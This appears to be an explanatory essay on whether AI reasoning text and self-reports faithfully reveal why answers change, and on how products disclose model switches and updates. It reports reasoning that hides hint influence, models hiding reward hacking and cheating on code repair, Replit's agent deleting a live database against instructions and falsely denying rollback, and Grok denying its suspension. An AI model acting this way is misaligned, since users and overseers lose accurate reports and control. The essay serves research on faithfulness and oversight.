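The hint test counts a text as unfaithful if it leaves out a cause. Some researchers instead ask whether the answer depends on the text, or whether the information behind the answer passes through the text. The same response can be faithful under one of these definitions and unfaithful under another.

Suppose a chatbot answers yes to a question. The user asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is no, and the chatbot now answers no. In its reasoning, the chatbot makes a plausible case for no but never mentions the professor. Researchers then find that the chatbot answers no 90% of the time when it has both the prompt and the reasoning, 30% when the reasoning is removed, and 60% when it can use the reasoning but not the prompt to answer.

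| Definition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions the cause | The professor is missing | Unfaithful |
| The answer depends on the text | Removing the text lowers "no" from 90% to 30% | Faithful |
| Information reaches the answer through the text | Blocking the prompt lowers "no" from 90% to 60% | Unfaithful, because part of the influence bypasses the text |

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the third definition precise. If P is the prompt, T the reasoning text and A the answer, a faithful text has to meet three requirements:

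- **Sufficiency:** H(A | T) is low, so the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | T) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer to someone who already has the text.
- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer.

The chatbot's reasoning meets only the last of these. Given the text alone, the answer is "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, which is an uncertainty of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. If the text alone had also led to "no" 90% of the time, the prompt would have added nothing. The text would then have been complete without mentioning the professor, because his opinion would have affected the answer only through the arguments it produced.

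In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked how likely a model was to give its final answer after each step of reasoning. In some small models trained on a stronger model's outputs, written reasoning that never mentioned a hint still steered the model towards the hinted answer. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, written reasoning that acknowledged the hint often had little effect, because the model already favoured the hinted answer before it began reasoning.

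In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete texts for unfaithful ones, since any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. The test labelled at least 80% of texts from three small models unfaithful. When they replaced those texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases the answer depended on the text, even though the text had left out the hint.

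They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If c of n sampled texts mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor hint and 16 texts, the chance was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. With hints in tags or visual markers, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as evidence that many of the texts were merely incomplete. But if only 10% of texts mention a hint, there is still about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 will. A user normally sees one text, and nine times out of ten it would leave out the hint.

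Their argument works well for someone who asks how the chatbot arrived at no, but less well for someone who asks why its answer changed from yes to no. The professor's opinion is the only difference between the two prompts, so a text that leaves it out can't explain the change, even if everything in the text influenced the answer. An explanation of a change has to mention the cause, although mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it affected the answer.

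### When the reasoning affects the answer

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) tested how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting it short or adding mistakes. They found that this dependence varied widely between tasks and was often lower in more capable models. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024) questioned how to interpret the differences between models. A weak model that tends to choose option A whatever the question will give the same answer with or without its reasoning, which the test counts as unfaithfulness. When they adjusted for such preferences, weaker models' high unfaithfulness scores became low. They also suggested that larger models may store the knowledge in their weights, and so may not need to write it down to answer correctly.

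A false step in a model's reasoning seems much more likely to lead to a wrong answer when the question is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct answers, changed one step of the reasoning to something false, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

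The arithmetic errors were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were false statements, so the type of error might have caused the difference. To test this, Jia and Mu put false statements in the easy arithmetic and numerical errors in harder arithmetic. The false statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases and the numerical errors in 64.5%, so difficulty was clearly the larger factor. The pattern was weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, which was less likely to follow the errors. Because the errors were artificial, these rates don't measure how often models follow their own mistakes.

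A model's written reasoning is therefore least informative to users when the question is easy for the model. If the model would have reached the same answer even if one step had been false, a difference in that step between March and June is unlikely to explain a different answer.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, including several on sale in early 2026, and again deleted one reasoning step at a time. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a step changed the answer 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini. They describe reasoning like GPT-5.4's as decoration.

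But a low score may only mean that the steps repeat each other. For a review that called a film "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several steps that all pointed to a negative verdict. Any one of them was enough, so deleting one could not show whether the model had used the others. Kimi-K2.5 is a clearer case. It got 2% of school maths problems right without writing steps and 96% with them, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

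Reasoning steps mattered more when the evidence conflicted. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models whose steps had seemed decorative, deleting one step changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single cue.

### Prompting and training for better reasons

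Asking a model to justify itself does not seem to make its explanation much more faithful, though a longer explanation can look more careful. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. They tested this on one model and 100 reviews, so other prompts might do better.

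The evidence on training is mixed. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a reward. Basu and Chakraborty credit it for the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and contrast them with Grok-4, which also writes out its reasoning but scored poorly. However, xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Grok-4's reasoning this way, and Basu and Chakraborty classified the model partly by its behaviour, which makes the comparison circular. They also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

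Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought small improvements that soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit flaws in the reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising because a reward for the right answer gives a model no direct incentive to report how it got there.

One alternative is to change how the model learns from the reward. One method that Jia and colleagues tried blocks the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during weight updates, so training favours information that passes through the reasoning. They tested it on code repair, where a model can cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table while its reasoning describes a real search for the bug. They report that their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning text. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion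 weights.

It is also hard to tell whether such training has worked. When Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged influential hints in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on several of the measures, but the DeepSeek model scored as more faithful on one measure of necessity, despite acknowledging fewer hints. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that logically support each new step with the ones that the model's predictions depend on, and reports that fine-tuning can bring the two closer together without lowering accuracy. A text could improve by this standard and still leave out a hint that influenced the answer.

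Rewarding models directly for mentioning hints would be simpler, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that this might train them to mention hints rather than report what influenced them. For example, a model could learn to cite every document in its context, whether or not it affected the answer, so users would see the true cause listed among several false ones.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models on groups of related responses instead of one response at a time. If a chatbot agrees with whatever each user believes, each reply may look sensible alone, and the problem appears only when someone compares them. Developers could reward a model for correctly describing how its answers vary, such as which of two requests it would refuse. Such descriptions are closer to what users need when they ask about a change. But this is only a proposal, and Pres and colleagues cite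 an experiment in which training for consistency made models agree with users more.

### Using an incomplete explanation

A model's reasoning text can be useful even if it is incomplete. If it refers to a document or an earlier conversation, the user can check whether that caused the change. Young notes that Baker and colleagues defend monitoring on similar grounds, since reasoning text can help people detect bad behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation.

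The user learns much less when the model's reasoning doesn't mention a cause. In Young's experiments, about two thirds of the answers that switched because of a supposed previous answer came with reasoning that did not openly rely on it. A user would therefore be wrong to rule out the earlier conversation as a cause just because the reasoning shows no sign of it.

Users also have to judge one text at a time, whereas most studies report averages. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, point out that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so a single text can't be checked against it. They had two experts label more than 1,000 texts from four models. The experts judged about 23% of the texts behind correct answers to be unfaithful, compared with 52% of those behind wrong ones. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that the text behind it is faithful.

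The experts looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided arguments. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation. A smooth argument that left out the professor could easily have passed. The high agreement between the experts shows that they applied the same criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria detect every hidden cause.

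A user who suspects that a document or remark changed the answer can often test this by starting a new conversation without it and asking the question several times, since a single answer may be due to chance. If the old answer keeps coming back, that is better evidence than anything in the reasoning text. But users can't remove a hidden system prompt or restore last month's model. The hint and flip-pair experiments also changed only the prompt, so even if a model always mentioned hints, its explanations might not reveal anything about an update to its weights.

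## Whether a system can know why it changed

People who notice a change in a chatbot often ask it about the change. It will nearly always give an answer, but it can know the cause only if it has received some evidence of it.

### Two conditions

Suppose a company lowers a chatbot's reasoning effort from high to medium overnight, and the next day a user asks why its answers have become careless. The chatbot can report the true cause only if two conditions hold:

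1. The cause left a trace that the chatbot can reach when it writes its reply.
2. The reply depends on that trace, so a different trace would have led to a different reply.

If the company's software applies the new setting without mentioning it in the context, the first condition probably fails. If the system prompt states the effort level, the trace is available, but the chatbot's reply may not depend on it. The chatbot could still blame heavy traffic because people often give that explanation online.

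A reply that fails either condition can still be right. Companies do lower such settings, and a chatbot that learned this in training might guess correctly. But anyone who follows the news could make the same guess, and the chatbot might make it even if the company had changed nothing.

To explain a change, a system also needs information about its earlier state. If it sees only a note that reasoning effort is medium, it can't know that the setting was high yesterday. The user can paste in an old answer for comparison, but that shows only that the behaviour changed, not why.

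*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets similar requirements for introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Among other things, the report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not be something the model worked out by rereading its own output. A model that correctly calls itself a language model may fail the causal requirement, because it may only be repeating a phrase it learned in training. The rule against rereading matters less to users, because a chatbot that rereads its earlier answer and reports a mistake has told them something useful, even if they could have found the mistake themselves.

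### People invent reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people gave confident but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In one, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings arranged in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements and instead explain them using common beliefs about what makes people like things.

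In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they typically explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

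Later researchers questioned how much these experiments prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants could not have known the answer, because the researchers asked each person about an effect that only a comparison of differently treated groups would reveal. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have influenced the shoppers only indirectly. If the shoppers looked from left to right and found no pair better than the others, they might have settled on the last one. They would then have been partly right to deny that they chose it for its position.

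Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, they noticed the swap 80% of the time. People may therefore have better access to their reasons than their first answers suggest.

Smith and Miller's objection applies even more directly to chatbots. A user can compare conversations from March and June, but the chatbot normally has access only to the current one. Careful questioning may also help less than it did with the photographs, where people explained their own choices, because an updated model would be explaining an answer that an earlier model gave.

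### Causes in the visible context

The first condition holds when the cause is a document, a remark or a line in the system prompt, because the model receives that text whenever it replies. The hint tests showed that the second condition often fails.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to fix this with training. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether its answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. The copy got both right 83.4% of the time, and the untrained model 8.9%. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers did change.

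Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B, and it was right 58.1% of the time. One model can therefore learn a lot about another from examples. They attribute at least part of the remaining gap to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack.

Similarity might also explain the gap. In another of their tests, Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 at describing what features inside its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, represented, about the same as the successor's own score of 76.2. Lindsey notes that Siyuan Song and colleagues argue that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that each model most resembles itself. If so, an updated model might describe its previous version well and present that as a description of itself.

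Some evidence suggests that models have privileged access to their own workings even without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were consistently more useful for predicting their behaviour. But an explanation can help predict behaviour and still leave out the hint that changed an answer.

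Even a perfect report of this kind would cover only the text the model has. If the company edited the system prompt last night, the model could quote the new version but could only guess what was in the old one, unless someone had told it.

### Causes in the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity consists of the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. Lindsey tested whether Claude models can report on this activity by planting concepts in it. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activity at one layer just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the pattern back during a different conversation:

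h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's normal activity at that layer, v is the pattern for the concept, and α sets the pattern's strength. The experimenter told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own reply. None of the standard Claude models falsely reported a thought in 100 trials with nothing injected. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

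Both conditions seem to have held in the successful trials, but the model had been told what to look for. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Users who ask about a change usually can't tell the model what to look for.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent replies but named it correctly in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of the wrong concepts Qwen named.

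Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without being able to identify it, and then make up an explanation of what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. A similar ability might let a chatbot report that something was wrong, but its explanation of what was wrong would be unreliable.

Some of the detections may also have been false. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen with a planted concept claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it said yes to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question at that layer, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself.

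Training also influences what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B, before its developers trained it as an assistant, reported a planted concept about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one. The assistant version made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of planted concepts at one injection strength. When the researchers removed the part of its activity that drives refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%.

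Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar improvement without altering the model. After a Qwen model with 32 billion weights read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A chatbot's denial that anything has changed inside it is weak evidence, because training may have taught it to deny such changes.

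*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that, without training, a model's reports hardly depended on a "pain state" that researchers had planted in it. The state changed the model's behaviour, and software could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The researchers could even train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

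A trace of earlier activity can also mislead a system about why it acted. In another experiment, Lindsey made Claude's reply a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. If he had planted the word's concept in Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason for it. Planting the concept afterwards had no such effect, so Claude's answer depended on its earlier activity. Like the people who defended the wrong photograph, Claude was explaining a choice it had not made, but here the researcher had also altered the evidence of what it had intended.

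These experiments insert a foreign pattern into a model that otherwise works normally. An update may leave no such pattern to detect, because the new activity is normal for the updated model.

### Causes in training

An updated model has no copy of its old weights to compare with the new ones, but training can leave traces it can report. Lindsey describes research in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked. In another study, researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly set levels of importance for their attributes, and it could then report those levels accurately. But these reports describe how a model behaves now, and a model that had always taken risks could describe itself in the same way.

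In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how they had been changed. They made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with that version's secret code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights that makes an altered model name its topic when asked.

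The adapter was tested on the remaining 100 versions, and a language model scored the answers on a five-point scale for how close they were to the true topics. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. An auditor could use such a tool on a model whose training data the developer hasn't disclosed.

However, the adapter learned to report only one kind of change. When the altered versions had learned news stories instead of favourite topics, its score fell to 1.25. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret codes, but the adapters failed on all 100 test versions for each of the five models. A user who noticed unexpected basketball references could learn that training had added them, but not what triggered them.

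Even correct reports can fail the second condition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that with ordinary fine-tuning, models learned to report an internal signal without their reports depending on it. For example, suppose a developer trains a chatbot to report its effort level, and every hard question in training is paired with high effort. The chatbot could learn to report "high" whenever a question is hard, and would then be wrong if the developer lowered the effort for all questions. The researchers solved the problem by altering the signal during training, so that reports had to follow it to be correct.

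A developer's reason for an update, such as the scanner firmware in the stroke example, may not be in the weights. Even a model that could describe every change in its behaviour would have to guess this reason or learn it from the developer.

### Causes in the surrounding product

Routing, filters and account actions happen outside the model, which has no direct access to them, although some product settings leave signs in its output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan report that a language model correctly identified its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that Song and colleagues later found that models judge their own temperature no better than they judge that of other models. The clues to the setting were therefore in the text, where any reader could have used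 them.

An account suspension may not leave even that kind of clue. On August 11, 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked why, Grok gave conflicting answers. One cited its statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes another that cited responses people had seen as antisemitic, and a third claiming that Grok "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension was fake. The Indian news site BOOM found a French answer that cited statistics on race and homicide, and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reports.

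The claim that there had been no suspension was false, but nobody has publicly established whether any of the other explanations was right. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason, but gave no details. Gizmodo (2025) reports that X cited "inappropriate posts", while RTHK reports that there was no official explanation. X's press team did not immediately reply to The Hill.

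Musk was probably right that Grok didn't know why it had been suspended. To know, it would have needed a record of the suspension in its context, and its contradictory answers suggest that it had no reliable one. Several of the answers were reasonable guesses from public events, such as Grok's praise of Hitler only weeks earlier. Each answer might have convinced a user who saw only that one.

In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. The agent told him he could not recover the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the product had a one-click restore.

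The agent may not have had the relevant information in its context, but it could run commands, so it might have been able to look for a backup before answering. It also said it had "panicked", as a person might after such a mistake, but nobody has shown that anything like panic caused the deletion. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, which addressed a cause in the product, the agent's ability to change live data.

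A company can give a chatbot the record it lacks by having its software add a dated note to the context whenever the software suspends an account, switches models or blocks a request. The chatbot might still ignore or embellish the note, so the company should test it with different notes and check that its explanations change to match. Showing users the note would let them check the explanation too.

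## Records, notices and reasons required by law

When a product's software switches models, blocks a request or installs a new version, it can record the time, the versions involved and the rule that applied. A structured explanation shows users part of this record, so they see a recorded event rather than an inferred cause.

### One switch, three questions

Suppose a pharmacy student is revising with Claude Opus 5.5. She attaches her lecture notes and asks how a certain toxin affects nerve cells, and the reply comes from Opus 5, a less capable model. She might have three questions about this:

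- **Event:** Did another model answer?
- **Trigger:** What made the software switch?
- **Judgement:** Why did the safety filter treat her request as risky?

Programmers who connect to Claude directly and turn on automatic fallback get a record of each switch. According to Anthropic, the response contains a marker wherever one model takes over from another. The marker gives the names of both models and the category of the filter that triggered the switch, which here would be biology.

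The record contains almost nothing about the judgement. If no other model takes over, the refusal comes with a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic's example is a request declined "because it could enable cyber harm". This restates the category rather than giving a reason, so it would apply equally to a request to write malware and to a harmless question that the filter had misread.

Even Anthropic might struggle to give a better answer. The filters are also AI systems, as Anthropic notes, so their judgements can be just as hard to explain. The lecture notes may have caused the switch, which the student could check by removing them and asking again. Anthropic could run such tests and add the results to its notice, but that part of the notice would be a post hoc explanation. It would also show people who want to misuse the model how to reword their requests.

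A record labelled "biology" can correctly identify the filter that intervened but wrongly suggest that the student asked something dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger its biology and cybersecurity filters, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the safeguards on that model as "intentionally broad". A notice that "our biology filter flagged this request" would therefore be accurate, but one that "your request could cause biological harm" might not be.

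The record of the trigger is sometimes missing too. When a refusal doesn't match a named category, the category field stays empty. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a refusal by the model itself returns the same stop reason as a block by a filter, and the category identifies the filter. If the category is empty, a programmer may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request.

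For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic's software keeps a record of which model took over, and it can send later requests in the conversation straight to that model. The replies to those requests contain no switch marker, because no model declined the requests. Each reply still includes the name of the model that answered, but a programmer who looked only for markers would conclude that the original model had returned.

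### Displayed changes that people miss

Aircraft have displayed automatic changes to pilots for decades, and researchers have studied whether pilots notice them. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen speed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. In early systems, modes changed only when the pilot gave a command. Later systems could also change modes by themselves, for example when the aircraft reached a programmed altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe state.

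Sarter and Woods describe how such a change contributed to a crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In that phase of flight, selecting a lower altitude activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines went to idle and the autopilot ignored programmed altitude limits. Since the pilot wasn't expecting a new mode, he may not have been watching the display closely. The crew discovered the mode change only 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

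Twenty airline pilots also flew a simulated mission. When they had to abort a takeoff, 65% were unaware that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Some could describe the active modes correctly afterwards but hadn't used this knowledge when they needed it. Only four pilots managed the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he had just been trying to follow standard procedure.

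Better displays have not stopped pilots from missing mode changes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of changes, even though the display briefly drew a green box around each new mode. It also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. On a 2007 flight, a Boeing 737 changed mode after meeting turbulence from another aircraft. Neither pilot noticed the change until a controller intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

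Looking at a notice also doesn't guarantee that a user understands it. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that pilots can look directly at an indication without becoming aware of what it means.

These figures can't be applied directly to chatbots. Pilots have far more to watch, and the green box disappears, whereas Claude's label stays with the answer. But pilots are trained to monitor modes, and most chatbot users are not. Chatbot users can also miss a change that stays in effect. According to Anthropic, after an automatic switch the model menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, so a student who overlooked the notice could spend the evening wondering why the answers had become worse.

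Some of aviation's remedies could work for chatbots. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design that reduces about 25 modes to seven and labels each by what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB". A label like "Answered by Opus 5" is exact, but it helps only people who know how Opus 5 differs from Opus 5.5. "Answered by a model that is weaker at biology" would be more useful to most users. The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-3* notes that Airbus and Boeing also recommend that pilots say mode changes aloud. Having to act on a change in this way makes the crew less likely to overlook it.

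Claude has a setting with a similar effect. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a request would have gone to another model. They can then edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Users can't miss the pause, but it interrupts those who would have been happy with the less capable model's answer.

Companies could also measure whether people notice a change. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) outlines a study of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in which researchers artificially changed the displayed mode to see who would notice. A chatbot company could ask volunteers at the end of a session which model had written each answer.

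### From silent switches to visible ones

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model. The Decoder reported that users received no notice of the switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that users could not turn the system off, and quoted one user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

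Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system chose a model separately for each message, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Naming the model only on request is a poor substitute for a notice, because users who don't suspect a switch won't ask. The model named may also not be the one that wrote the earlier reply. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and a stricter model answers. She then asks, "Which model are you?" Her new message isn't emotional, so the software might send it back to the default model, which could truthfully give its own name. She would wrongly conclude that the default model had written the earlier reply. Labelling each answer with the model that wrote it avoids this problem.

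Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible one in June 2026, after criticism of Fable 5. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible after apology* (2026) describes the safeguard as one against distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Researchers objected that secretly worsened answers could distort their evaluations. A scientist comparing Fable 5 with a rival might have unknowingly published a score that the safeguard had lowered. After the change, users could see when suspected requests were sent to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false alarms while the filters improve.

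A fallback notice covers one conversation, but companies also notify whole groups of users about changes. In a recent entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI said that some Plus and Pro users may see a different model in one of the default settings. Users who read the entry still have to check their own settings to find out whether the change affected them.

### Release notes and update cards

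Release notes usually describe a new version's behaviour in general terms. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that users of GPT-5.2 Instant should notice responses that were "more measured and grounded in tone". This could help someone whose chatbot had become less enthusiastic about her business plan, but she still couldn't tell whether the update, her wording or chance had caused a particular answer.

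Hatherley proposes a more detailed document called an update card. After each update, the developer would list changes in the model's performance, training data, limitations and biases. The card might also describe changes in the model's "point of view", such as whether it now diagnoses a condition more readily. This would improve on current practice, since developers often update a model without revising its documentation.

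He also sees two weaknesses in his proposal. If a system changes every other day, nobody will have time to write the cards, and busy users will struggle to read them. And a card describes the model in general, so it may not help a doctor with the patient in front of her.

### Disclosing only the changes that matter

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold to address overload. The provider decides what to measure, such as accuracy, stability and performance for particular groups of patients, and uses the results to place the system in one of several levels. If an update moves the system to another level, the provider has to take stronger action, such as reassessing the system or withdrawing the update. The threshold is for smaller changes, which regulators would allow but users may still need to know about.

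If m(t₀) is the list of measurements when the system was first deployed and m(tᵢ) is the list after update i, the provider discloses the update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε.

Δ measures how different the two lists are, and ε is the largest difference the provider may leave undisclosed. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that Δ could be the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements.

They apply this to the stroke system described earlier, which began to recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. They give no figures. As an example, suppose the update raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 and the share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer from 0.30 to 0.40. Δ is then 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, which is above a threshold of 0.05, so the provider has to disclose the update.

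If the provider had measured the transfer rate only across all ages combined, the doctors might not have been told about the same update. If a fifth of patients are over 75 and nothing changed for the rest, the overall rate rises by just 0.02, which is below the Δ of 0.03. The rule therefore works only if the provider chose the right groups to measure before it knew where the change would occur. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the measurements or the threshold, and they want providers to justify and document their choices for each system.

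The fixed baseline catches gradual change, because a series of small updates can eventually cross the threshold even if none would alone. But it can miss reversals. Suppose the provider discloses the update, the doctors get used to it, and the provider then restores the original version. Δ returns to zero, so the rule requires no notice, even though the system has just changed as much as it did before. Comparing each update with the last version users knew about would fix this and still catch gradual change.

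Once an update passes the threshold, different people need different amounts of detail. Ferrario and Hatherley propose showing the emergency doctors a short banner in the program they already use, with the date of the update and a warning about patients over 75. One click would open a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. The auditors would get a full technical record.

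They also want users to acknowledge important notices, so that everyone can later establish who knew what. If the provider decides an update is too small to disclose, it takes documented responsibility for that decision. These records would have helped to settle who was at fault when the junior doctor kept the wrong patient under observation. But clicking "OK" proves only that a notice appeared, and the pilots who strayed from their path also had the correct mode on their displays.

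### Can a general notice explain a single case?

A general notice can be more informative about an individual than Hatherley's objection suggests. In the example above, the system now recommends transfer for 40 of every 100 patients over 75, up from 30 under the old version, so at least 10 of those 40 recommendations are new. A doctor who sees a transfer recommendation for an 80-year-old therefore knows there is a considerable chance that the old version would not have made it.

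The real proportion could be much higher. If the new version dropped 20 of the old recommendations and added 30, three quarters would be new. An update card should therefore show how many recommendations changed in each direction as well as the overall rates.

If the provider keeps the old version, it can do better still by running both versions on each patient's data. The doctor might then see that the previous version would have recommended monitoring. That is a fact about her patient, and finding it out requires no theory of how the model works. She still wouldn't know why the versions disagree or which one is right, but she would know to look at the case more carefully. In a busy emergency department, the software could show the comparison only when the two versions disagree.

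### Two company post-mortems

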